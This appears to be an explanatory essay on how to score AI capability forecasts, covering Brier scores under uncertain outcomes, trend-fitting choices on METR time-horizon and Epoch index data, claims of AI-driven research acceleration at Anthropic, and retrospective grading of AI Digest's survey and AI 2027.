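A checker can show how lenient the test was by publishing the range of forecasts that would have passed, along with the verdict. The checker can also test whether a rival forecast would have failed. If predictions that progress would stop and that it would double in speed both pass, the result is no reason to prefer either. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes this kind of argument about growth curves, including one that eventually levels off.

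### Events that may or may not have happened

For yes/no questions, the uncertainty can be expressed as q, the probability that the event occurred given all the evidence. For a forecast p, weighting the Brier scores for the two outcomes by their probabilities gives the expected score:

q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term depends on the forecast. The second term reflects uncertainty about what happened and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when q is 50%. This is Bessac and Naveau's averaging approach applied to a yes/no event.

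Suppose one person forecast 0.8 and another 0.4. The difference between their expected scores is 0.8q − 0.48, so the first person does better only if q exceeds 0.6.

| Probability that the event occurred (q) | Expected score of 0.8 forecast | Expected score of 0.4 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

The ranking always switches halfway between the two forecasts. A checker who wants only to rank these two people therefore needs only enough evidence to tell whether q is above or below 0.6.

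Even that can be difficult. Suppose the question is whether Claude Opus 4.6's true 50% horizon was longer than 8 hours. METR's estimate of 12 hours implies a q of about 0.73 if the checker treats METR's interval as a normal curve on the log scale and has no other information. Barry's fit with a common slope for all models gave about 8 hours 20 minutes, which implies a q of about 0.52 with the same spread. The person who forecast 0.8 does better under METR's fit and worse under Barry's, although both fits use the same test results.

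Whoever sets q therefore has a lot of power over the result. A forecaster could set q equal to their own forecast and make the first term zero, so someone else should set it, preferably someone who hasn't seen the forecasts. Setting q to 0.5 because the evidence is disputed isn't neutral, since it favours people who forecast near 50%.

If somebody has audited the records, the checker can use known error rates instead of estimating q for each event. Let y be 1 if the record shows that the event happened and 0 if it doesn't. Let r₀ be the chance that the record wrongly shows an event, and r₁ the chance that it misses a real one. Ferro's corrected Brier score is:

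(p − y)² + r_y[(p − y)² − (p − 1 + y)²] / (1 − r₀ − r₁)

where r_y is r₁ when y is 1 and r₀ when y is 0.

For example, a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a model will solve a certain programming problem, and the automatic tests reject a fifth of correct solutions but never accept a wrong one, so r₁ is 0.2 and r₀ is 0. The corrected score is −0.11 if the tests accept the solution and 0.64 if they reject it. Individual scores can again look strange, but if the model really solved the problem, the average is 0.8 × (−0.11) + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.04, the same score that perfect tests would give.

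The correction assumes that, given the true outcome, errors in the record are independent of the forecast. This generally fails when the event is a continuous quantity passing a threshold, as Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) note in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. Many AI questions have this form, such as whether a score will exceed 90%. Cases near the threshold are hard to forecast and easy to record wrongly. Wessel and colleagues let the error rates vary with the forecast, which keeps the average right but means the score is no longer proper. They also consider the estimate unreliable when 1 − r₀ − r₁ is below 0.05. At zero, the record would be equally likely to show the event whether or not it had happened.

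### Scoring against every defensible record

When the dispute is about which measurement to use, assigning a probability can't settle it, but the checker can score the forecasts against each defensible record and report all the results. Suppose three people forecast GPT-5's time horizon without naming a task suite. The table gives the factor by which each forecast missed.

| Forecast | Error against TH1 (138 minutes) | Error against TH1.1 (214 minutes) |
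|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 1.38 | 2.14 |
| 150 minutes | 1.09 | 1.43 |
| 230 minutes | 1.67 | 1.07 |

The 150-minute forecast scores better than the 100-minute one on both suites, so the dispute doesn't affect that ranking. The ranking of the 150-minute and 230-minute forecasts reverses between suites. On a log scale, two forecasts tie when the outcome equals their geometric mean, which is 122 minutes for 100 and 150, and 186 minutes for 150 and 230. GPT-5's estimate is above 122 minutes on both suites but above 186 on only one. Even on TH1.1 alone, METR's interval implies only about a 65% chance that the true value is above 186 minutes.

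Wessel and colleagues found the same thing on a much larger scale when they compared two AI weather models with a leading physics-based system on forecasts of record-breaking heat in 2022. They scored the forecasts mainly against two widely used reconstructions of the weather, ERA5 and HRES-fc0. ERA5 contains 622,799 cases of record heat and HRES-fc0 contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. Against HRES-fc0, the AI models clearly outperformed the physics-based system. Against ERA5, the physics-based system had better Brier scores for record heat 72 hours ahead, though not 84 hours ahead.

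Part of the reason is that AI weather models inherit the biases of their training data. An older AI model trained on ERA5 beat the physics-based system when scored against ERA5 but lost to it when scored against HRES-fc0. Human forecasters may have a similar advantage when the checker scores them on the benchmark version they extrapolated from.

Wessel and colleagues then checked the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, where the better AI model improved on the physics-based system's Brier score for record heat by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. The station data aren't fully independent of the two reconstructions, which both use them, but neither AI model had trained on them directly. The error-corrected scores also favoured the AI models, whichever reconstruction the researchers treated as the truth. Together these results are good evidence for the AI models,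 which the HRES-fc0 comparison alone could not have provided. AI capability forecasts can rarely be checked against a third record like this.

The main objection to using several records is that a checker who likes a forecast can keep adding records until one agrees with it. Ramon, who studied seasonal forecasts with Ferro and others, warns that picking even a single reference arbitrarily introduces error. The best protection is to list the records and the reasons for including them before comparing any forecasts, then publish every result. If no ranking of the forecasts holds across the records, the checker should report that the evidence doesn't settle which forecast is better.

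### Rules for settling the question

People who run forecasting competitions usually need a single answer to each question. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, compares its resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two careful readers understand a question differently, one of them may unfairly get a bad score. A rule fixed in advance protects forecasters from this and stops the judge from choosing an outcome afterwards.

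The drawback is that a fixed rule can give an arbitrary result. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* describes a market on the exchange Kalshi that was resolved by the letter of its rules, contradicting the headline question, and many traders lost real money as a result. The usual defence is that everyone could read the rule in advance. That makes the rule fair between forecasters, but it also encourages them to predict how the rule will work out instead of what will happen. Ferro makes the same complaint about noisy observations.

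To limit the problem, Metaculus asks question writers in its checklist whether they want to forecast a particular source or the "true answer", and assumes the true answer unless the writer stresses otherwise. Administrators can replace an inadequate source and correct a wrong resolution. For most benchmark forecasts, it is probably best to use a fixed rule for the official verdict and report the scores under other records beside it.

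An independent panel can handle situations the rule's author didn't foresee. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured animal product for less than $100. At the deadline, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as selling something regularly, so an arbiter had to decide. Metaculus appoints a "Resolution Council", which can be one person or several, for questions it considers especially important.

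But judges have opinions about AI progress too, and may know the forecasters, which could bias their estimates. Organizers can reduce this bias by appointing the panel before the outcome, hiding the forecasts from it and publishing each judge's estimate of q. Adding judges won't help if they share the same bias. Organizers also need to decide how to combine the estimates. If three judges say 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the mean is 0.6 and the forecasters at 0.8 and 0.4 tie, while the median is 0.5 and the second forecaster wins.

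The remaining option is to cancel the question. Metaculus doesn't score "Ambiguous" questions, where nobody can establish what happened, or "Annulled" ones, where the facts are clear but the question is poorly specified. This avoids penalizing forecasters for a bad question, but it removes the hardest cases from their records. Some hard cases are never asked, because Metaculus normally rejects proposed questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve.

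Cancelling questions can also distort forecasts if one answer is more likely to be cancelled than the other. Metaculus warns about questions that can realistically only resolve "yes" or be cancelled. Questions about long time horizons can have the opposite problem, where they can only resolve "no" or be cancelled. Suppose a question asks whether any model will exceed 24 hours on TH1.1, and the judge cancels it if models pass the 16 hours that METR can measure reliably. Only "no" can then be scored, so forecasters do best by forecasting 0%, even if they expect rapid progress.

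A checker can show how much a cancelled question might have mattered by scoring it as both a "yes" and a "no". For AI Digest's unscored question about OpenAI's persuasion rating, a "no" would have made the average score over the four risk questions 0.233, slightly better than always answering 50%. A "yes" would have made it 0.283, worse than always answering 50%.

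## Trends fitted after the data are in

A fitted trend is often the forecast itself and is also the usual baseline for judging other forecasts. Someone who fits it after seeing the results can choose when it starts, which models it includes, what shape it has and whether it changes direction. Each choice may be sensible, but different combinations can produce very different growth rates from the same results. A close fit is therefore weak evidence until the trend has correctly predicted results that weren't used to fit it.

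### One set of results, several growth rates

Changing only the start date shortens METR's TH1.1 doubling time from 196 days (models since 2019) to 131 (since 2023) or 89 (since 2024). The 196-day figure implies 3.6-fold growth a year, and the 89-day figure implies 17-fold. METR's confidence interval for the 131-day figure contains neither of the others. METR published no interval for the 89-day figure, which is based on the fewest models.

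The choice of a single early model can account for much of the difference between fitted trends. The two versions of GPT-4 have almost the same TH1.1 horizon, 3.5 and 3.6 minutes, but OpenAI released them nearly eight months apart. On a line from the March 2023 version to GPT-5, the horizon doubles every 148 days, a 5.5-fold increase per year, compared with every 109 days, or about tenfold per year, on a line from the November version. Growth looks faster with the later start because it leaves out a period without progress.

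The recent speed-up may also be partly due to how task difficulty varies with length. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks barely get harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Leading models passed through this range between late 2023 and early 2025, so their horizons could have grown quickly even if their underlying ability was improving at a constant rate. This can't be the whole explanation, because the horizon still doubled every 113 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, both of which were beyond that range.

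The choice of models matters too. METR fits its trend to models that were the best available when they came out, which were 11 of the 14 it tested on TH1.1. That makes sense for forecasting the best model, but a model gets into this group by scoring higher than its predecessors, so models with lucky results are more likely to be included.

Suppose an analyst considers three start dates, two sets of models and three curve shapes, each with and without a break. That makes 36 possible trends, which overlap too much to count as 36 separate tests. But even five independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and ten have a 40% chance. If the analyst publishes only the most striking trend, readers can't tell how many others were tried.

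Extra parameters improve a trend's fit even when they capture nothing real. A straight line fitted to 11 models leaves nine degrees of freedom for the errors, so on average each useless parameter added to the line removes a ninth of its squared error, and three remove a third. Searching for the best break date removes more than fixing the date in advance.

### How soon a new result can decide

Two trends with doubling times of 89 and 196 days, starting from the same horizon, differ by a factor of two after t days, where:

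t(1/89 − 1/196) = 1, so t ≈ 163 days

METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes around an estimate of 320, an error of about a factor of two in either direction. The fast and slow trends also differ by about a factor of two after 163 days, so a new result exactly on the fast trend, with a similar error, would leave the slow trend at the edge of its interval. Someone who began with even odds between the two trends would then be about 87% confident in the fast one. A result halfway between them would leave the odds even.

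The intervals around the two predictions stop overlapping only when the trends are a factor of four apart, which takes about 326 days. Telling a doubling time of 131 days from one of 89 is harder, because those trends take 278 days to differ by even a factor of two. These figures assume that every model falls exactly on its trend, so the real waits are longer.

METR's suite was likely to stop giving reliable results before the two predictions were a factor of two apart. If the fast trend was right, the time horizon would grow from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to 16 hours, the limit of reliable measurement on TH1.1, in about 141 days. The predictions would not be a factor of two apart until three weeks later.

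The next leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, came out about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. The fast trend predicts a horizon of just over nine hours for it, and the slow trend predicts just under seven. METR's estimate was 12 hours, which is closer to the fast trend, but both predictions lie within its interval of 5 to 66 hours. They would still lie within it if the starting figure were lowered by 20%, the most that METR's March correction would require.

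Several models together give a better test. The table projects from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes to four later models, using each of the three doubling times that METR had published by March 2025: seven months for all models, about six months since 2023 and about three months for 2024 models alone. It uses TH1 throughout. The typical error is the average size of the miss on a log scale, converted back into a factor.

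| Doubling time | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Claude Opus 4.5 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 66 min | 95 min | 134 min | 136 min | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | 68 min | 104 min | 155 min | 157 min | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 83 min | 195 min | 431 min | 448 min | 1.6 times |
| *Outcome* | *94 min* | *138 min* | *173 min* | *289 min* | |

The three rates fit the nine months of results about equally well, though they imply very different results for later years. Their ranking also depends on a single model. Without GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the three-month rate comes first, with a typical error of 1.4 against 1.6 for the seven-month rate. METR did not retest that model on TH1.1, where the three-month rate does better still, with an error of 1.3 against 2.0. Someone who checked the forecasts on TH1.1 would probably conclude that the three-month rate was right, while someone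 who used all the TH1 results would call it a draw.

### Exponential growth or an S-curve

An exponential curve and an S-curve look much the same early on. The S-curve rises faster and faster until its inflection point, then slows and levels off. METR's original paper considered an S-curve but put the inflection point far in the future.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) dispute this in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted an S-curve to METR's TH1 horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and found that its inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. They argue that the data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth, but do not claim to have shown that a plateau is coming.

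They also propose that a model's horizon is its base ability, which comes mainly from size and training data, multiplied by a boost from training it to reason before answering. They model each factor as its own S-curve. In their fit, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning boost was due to reach its own in June 2026. They prove that the product of several S-curves can keep rising steeply as one curve succeeds another, then levels off after the last. On this view, extrapolating METR's exponential assumes that breakthroughs as large as reasoning will keep arriving. That assumption has some historical support, but it can't be inferred from the fitted curve.

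The paper compares the curves by mean squared error, measured in minutes:

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Two-part model with S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two-part model with flexible curves | 512 |
| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,875 |

The single S-curve's lead is less impressive than it looks, because measuring errors in minutes gives almost all the weight to the latest models. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by 10% adds about 300 to the total squared error, while predicting a tenth of the first GPT-4's 5.4 minutes adds only 24. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, where the tenfold error counts for far more than the 10% one. The single S-curve is also the only one of the five curves that Ge and colleagues fitted by minimizing the error in the table. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison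 unfair, and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

Although they did not offer the single S-curve as a forecast, it implies a ceiling that later results can test. A curve of this type is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection. The best TH1 horizon rose from 94 minutes in April 2025 to 138 in August, so the curve must have been at about 115 minutes at its inflection in early June, which puts its ceiling at roughly 230. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five days after the last model in the dataset, had a TH1 horizon of 289 minutes, but its interval was wide enough to include the ceiling. The curve failed within weeks of the paper's publication, when the interval for Opus 4.6 on TH1.1 began at 5 hours. Horizons on that suite are typically 16% higher, which would put the ceiling there at about four and a half hours.

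The two-part model is harder to test, because its projections stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, and by then the leading models had gone beyond what TH1.1 could measure. The 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November is evidence against a plateau, though that figure depends on how they joined the old and new suites.

A separate Bayesian reanalysis of METR's results concluded more broadly that the data can't show which growth curve is right. It estimated each task's difficulty and each model's ability together, and let ability follow one of four paths over time. One path corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, two to faster growth, and one levels off. When tested on results left out of the fit, all four versions had a Brier score of 0.067, and their total log scores over the whole dataset differed by at most about six points.

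The paths still give very different forecasts. The one that levels off almost never reaches a month-long horizon. For a far more distant milestone, an 80% horizon of 125 years, the expected date under exponential growth was about 1.7 years later than under an even mix of the two faster paths.

The large variation between tasks is part of the difficulty. In this analysis, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for AI as a typical task 4.7 times as long. A METR researcher replied that the analysis had left out models from before 2023, and that some of the paths would fit them badly. When the analyst added those models, the log scores came even closer together, within about three points. However, the early models introduced a kink that no single smooth curve fit well.

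Leaving out scattered results mostly tests how well a curve fills gaps in past data. Leaving out all the newest models and predicting their results would be a more relevant test of a forecast, but there would be few models to predict.

### A break in 2024

An analyst can fit two straight lines that meet at a break, rather than a smooth curve. The usual method tries every possible date for the break and keeps the one that gives the smallest error. Epoch AI did something similar with its capability index and found that the best score had risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year compared with about 8.

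The date when progress sped up affects which explanations are possible. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, on 12 September 2024. If progress sped up in April 2024, publicly released reasoning models can't have started it. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes the irony that a faster trend began in early 2024, just when people were saying that larger training runs had stopped producing gains. But a later Epoch AI analysis measures the current trend from September 2024, which fits well with reasoning models having caused the change. The data can hardly settle the date, because moving the break by five months shifts the later trend line by only about 3 points and there were so few leading models in those months.

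Later scores provide better evidence that the faster pace was real. Epoch AI's original analysis used data up to December 2025. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score rose from about 150 to 167, or nearly 16 points a year. At the old rate, it would have risen only about 9 points over that period, most of which came after the original data ended.

### A break at Anthropic

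In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

The multiple depends as much on the earlier rate as on the recent one. METR's main conclusion compares the past year with March 2024 to October 2025. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says the comparison is with the previous twelve months. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. These descriptions agree only if progress was steady before the break. According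 to Infobae, METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the recent trend is 29 points a year, a multiple of 1.9 implies an earlier rate of about 15 points a year. If a more normal rate were 20 points a year, the multiple would be about 1.45.

The date also matters. If an analyst treats October 2025 as fixed, the interval around the multiple leaves out the uncertainty from choosing that month. And a single jump can look like a lasting change of pace. Suppose the index was rising by 15 points a year, and halfway through the year a new model scored 9 points above the trend. If later models kept that gain but progress otherwise continued as before, a straight line through the year's evenly spaced results would have a slope of:

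15 + 1.5 × 9 = 28.5 points a year

That is 1.9 times the old rate, although the underlying pace never changed.

Claude Mythos Preview is an obvious candidate for such a jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argued that Anthropic had made about half a year's normal progress in two months, and asked whether this was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend. Todd reports that outside estimates put Mythos on the existing post-2024 trend of the public Epoch index. Anthropic's internal index is a different measure and probably includes more benchmarks.

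The main evidence that there was more than a jump comes from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. The newsletter thezvi says that with public models alone, one could still argue that the only change was a jump at Mythos. Adding the unreleased models makes that hard to defend, and also raised the estimate from the 1.7 in Anthropic's report on its Haiku 5.5 model to METR's 1.9.

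dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart without its trend lines, then with public models only, and then with only the largest models. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matched the data well. If so, the pace did increase, but by less than METR's central estimate. dprkay also noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models and score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. They may be different saved versions of the same trained models, in which case they add less independent evidence than their number suggests.

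Unreleased models can also bias a trend if an analyst dates them by the end of training but dates public models by release, because the unreleased models then appear too early on the chart. At 29 points a year, a two-month difference amounts to about 5 points and makes the end of the line steeper.

### Why Anthropic might have sped up

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun that year, offers a rival explanation for the break at Anthropic. The 2024 acceleration was mostly OpenAI's. Its models roughly doubled their pace around the arrival of reasoning models and overtook everyone else's, so the industry's trend and OpenAI's became almost the same. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024. Their pace roughly doubled in late 2025, and the change is visible even on the public index. The industry's best score has therefore not doubled its pace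 twice. Each company did so once, and Anthropic may simply have been later to train models to reason on a large scale.

METR allows for this, saying that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but stresses how uncertain the number is. Anthropic redacted the reasons for that attribution, as Cotra points out, so outsiders can't weigh it against nostalgebraist's explanation.

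Waiting may not resolve the question either. If AI assistance drives progress and keeps increasing, the pace should rise further, whereas late adoption of reasoning would raise it only once. But Cotra notes that discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so maintaining the faster pace requires ever more help from AI. A steady pace over the next year would therefore fit both explanations. A sharp rise would favour AI assistance, unless another input had also grown faster.

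Higher spending could also explain the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but Anthropic could have spent more on experiments, data or staff. METR saw figures on headcount and many kinds of training compute, though it says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and help others go faster. He promised a separate company analysis. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which is a modest reason to trust its finding.

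Cotra works out what the finding would mean for Anthropic's researchers. Let s be the part of growth that comes from better algorithms and c the part that comes from more training compute. To multiply total growth by a while c stays the same, growth from algorithms must increase by a factor of:

a + (a − 1)c/s

If c is between half of s and equal to s, doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times. She then assumes that researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally, so if that computing power doesn't grow faster, the speed-up in researchers' work must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times. Allowing for discoveries getting harder, she settles on about 10 times.

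Cotra notes that her estimate is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported. This agreement adds little support, because METR considered the informal staff polls very weak evidence and Cotra's estimate is extremely sensitive to the multiple she uses. Putting the ends of METR's interval, 1.5 and 2.8, into the same formula gives speed-ups from about 3 to 21 times, before any allowance for harder discoveries.

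The multiple also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold that is crossed when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. But METR's interval includes values below and above two, and METR compared the past year with a period that may have been slow, while the policy uses the fastest earlier rate. Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold therefore depends on which earlier period it uses as the baseline.

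### Testing a trend on new results

The most reliable remedy is to publish the trend before the results it will predict, and to specify its start date, set of models, curve and test conditions. To test for a break in the trend, the analyst should also state in advance how many new models must depart from the old line, and by how much. This prevents the analyst from trying several versions and keeping the one that fits the results best.

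When the data are already in, the analyst can at least penalize extra parameters. A common measure is the Akaike information criterion, where n is the number of data points, k the number of parameters and lower is better:

AIC = n × ln(mean squared error) + 2k

In Ge and colleagues' comparison, the two-part model with S-curves has six parameters for its path over time, while METR's exponential has two. With 15 models, the AIC is 91.7 for the two-part model and 91.4 for the exponential, so AIC's penalty for extra parameters cancels the two-part model's better fit. The usual correction for small samples puts the exponential about 10 points ahead. These figures are only an illustration, because AIC assumes that both curves were fitted by minimizing the same error, and they were not. The single S-curve remains well ahead after the penalty, although it was the first to fail on new data.

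Backtesting from successive past dates imitates real forecasting more closely. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* backtested six methods in February 2025, using 38 models and six benchmarks. Each method starts from either a model's release date or its training compute. Two methods predict the benchmark score directly, and the other four first predict a general measure of ability. That measure is either Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer, or PC-1, the single number that best summarises a model's scores across benchmarks.

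| Method | Error from training compute | Error from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the benchmark | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Through Elo | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

The naive trend predicts score directly from release date. Adding Elo reduces its error by about a quarter, which is a useful improvement. But Elo also gives by far the worst result when the forecast starts from training compute, a sign that errors measured on so few leading models are noisy. Some test periods were also only two months long, while the published forecasts looked almost a year ahead.

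The researchers based their forecasts on release date and Elo because PC-1 was not available for enough models. For SWE-bench Verified in January 2026, they predicted 54% with a simple harness and 87% with the best ones, though elsewhere the paper gives 55% and 85%. Anthropic had reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the best-harness forecast was about 6 points too high, or 4 by the paper's other figure. It was still much closer than assuming no change from 62.2%, the paper's figure for the best public harness with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Part of the miss may come from the benchmark, since a model that failed every problem OpenAI later found faulty could score at most 83.6%. Testing the simple-harness forecast would require running the new models with the researchers' own harness and its 50-message limit.

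On RE-Bench, the forecast for January 2026 was 0.73, and the best score at the end of 2025 was 1.13. The paper forecast that models would reach 1, the level of a human expert, around December 2026, about a year later than they did. It warned that its forecasts might be too low because they did not account for models that spend more computation on reasoning. That plausibly explains the miss on RE-Bench, but the same method's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. The actual date of reaching expert level on RE-Bench fell within the paper's 95% interval, but that interval was nearly eight years wide, from August 2025 to May 2033.

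## How published forecasts have been graded

Several forecasters have published scorecards for their AI predictions. Most graded their own work, so they also chose which results to count. Those choices can affect the overall grade as much as the forecasts do.

### AI Digest's survey for 2025

The 421 people who answered AI Digest's survey were not typical. AI Digest recruited most of them through X and its newsletter, and half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI published the respondents' median forecasts, the outcomes and the share of their 80% intervals that contained each outcome. The starting scores below include those of o3, which OpenAI announced during the survey.

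| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk rating | Low | 60% | Yes | |
| OpenAI raises its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear rating | Medium | 30% | Yes | |
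| OpenAI raises its model autonomy rating | Low | 65% | Yes | |
| OpenAI raises its persuasion rating | Medium | 40% | Annulled | |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The largest benchmark error was on Cybench, a set of problems from professional cybersecurity competitions, where the forecast was 62% and the outcome was 82%. Many respondents expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores, which might bring more scrutiny, so they were partly forecasting what companies would disclose. The highest score came from Anthropic, which ran only 39 of the 40 tasks, as Cotra noted in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026). Its model solved 32. Counting the missing task as a failure would lower the outcome to 80%, still far above the forecast.

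The forecasters were too optimistic on SWE-bench Verified, missing by 7.1 points. A forecast of no change after o3 would have been only slightly worse, missing by 9.2 points. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, because separate analyses put the error rate at 5–10%. OpenAI's audit found faults in at least 16% of the benchmark, so that explanation is more plausible than Epoch AI thought. But the forecast was too high even on a generous reading, because all the models Epoch AI had run solved only 87% of the problems between them.

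The edit to OSWorld's outcome, from 66.3% to 72.6%, increased the forecast's error but didn't change its direction. Greg Burnham, whom Epoch AI quotes, pointed out that a July update altered most of OSWorld's tasks and that about 10% of the instructions had changed since. The starting and final scores therefore come from largely different tasks, and some of the 48-point rise may not be progress. The interval figure may also predate the edit.

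Epoch AI considers the RE-Bench forecast of 1.1 basically right, but the outcome of 1.13 is an average over only five of the seven tasks. If the model had scored just 0.61, the old record, on each of the other two, its average would have been 0.98. The forecast is reasonably close to both figures, but its near-exact match with 1.13 could be luck. Some respondents forecast more than 1.82, Epoch AI's estimate of the highest possible average score, which suggests they had not checked how the scoring worked.

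Correcting the outdated revenue baseline reduces the forecasters' error but does not remove it. Applying the growth they expected to Epoch AI's later baseline gives $21.8 billion, and the actual figure was 1.4 times as high. Only two of the 33 forecasters who explained their forecasts had clearly confused annualised revenue (a month's revenue multiplied by 12) with revenue for the whole year, which is another possible source of the error.

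The persuasion question was annulled and the other three OpenAI questions all resolved "yes", so people who gave high probabilities to everything did well on those three.

The survey does little to settle the argument about AI timelines. Respondents who expected AI to overtake people by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

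### The pace of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the story, AI takes over programming in early 2027 and far surpasses people at every mental task by the end of that year. In February 2026, two of the writers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, graded its predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*.

They gave the numerical predictions a *pace multiplier*, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. One way to calculate such a multiplier is:

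pace = time the scenario took to reach a level ÷ time reality took to reach it

In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. If the deadline is the end of August and the rise is steady, that is 13 points in about 150 days. The best real score by then was 74.5%, which the scenario would have reached after 29 days, so progress was 29/150, or 0.19, of the scenario's pace. In late November, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%. The scenario would have reached that level after about 103 days, but it actually took about 235, which raises the pace to 0.44. These figures are illustrative and not the project's own, but they show how much the grade can depend on the date of the check.

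Kokotajlo and Lifland concluded that progress overall had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They grouped the predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the type of average. Without the grouping, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 are about computing power, where the scenario was mostly on pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland prefer to average by category because their main uncertainty is what AI can do with a given amount of computing power, not how much there will be. That is reasonable, but the weights would be more convincing if they had been published with the scenario.

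The table applies each figure to the scenario's takeoff, which runs from automated programming to superintelligence over 2027. It assumes the pace since April 2025 stays constant.

| Way of averaging | Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest category figure | 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| Headline figure | 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| Mean of individual predictions | 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
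| Median of individual predictions | 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

Changing the averaging method moves the projected end of the takeoff by almost a year and a half. Kokotajlo and Lifland also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved their extrapolation to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### Two curves for one forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland report two multipliers comparing actual progress on METR's 80% time horizon with their forecast. The first is 1.04, meaning progress was slightly ahead of the curve they had intended. To calculate it, they adjusted for the switch to TH1.1 and compared the results with a central path from their April 2025 forecasting model, chosen from the paths that lead to superhuman programming in March 2027. The second is 0.66, meaning progress was well behind the curve in the graph they originally shared, which contained an error.

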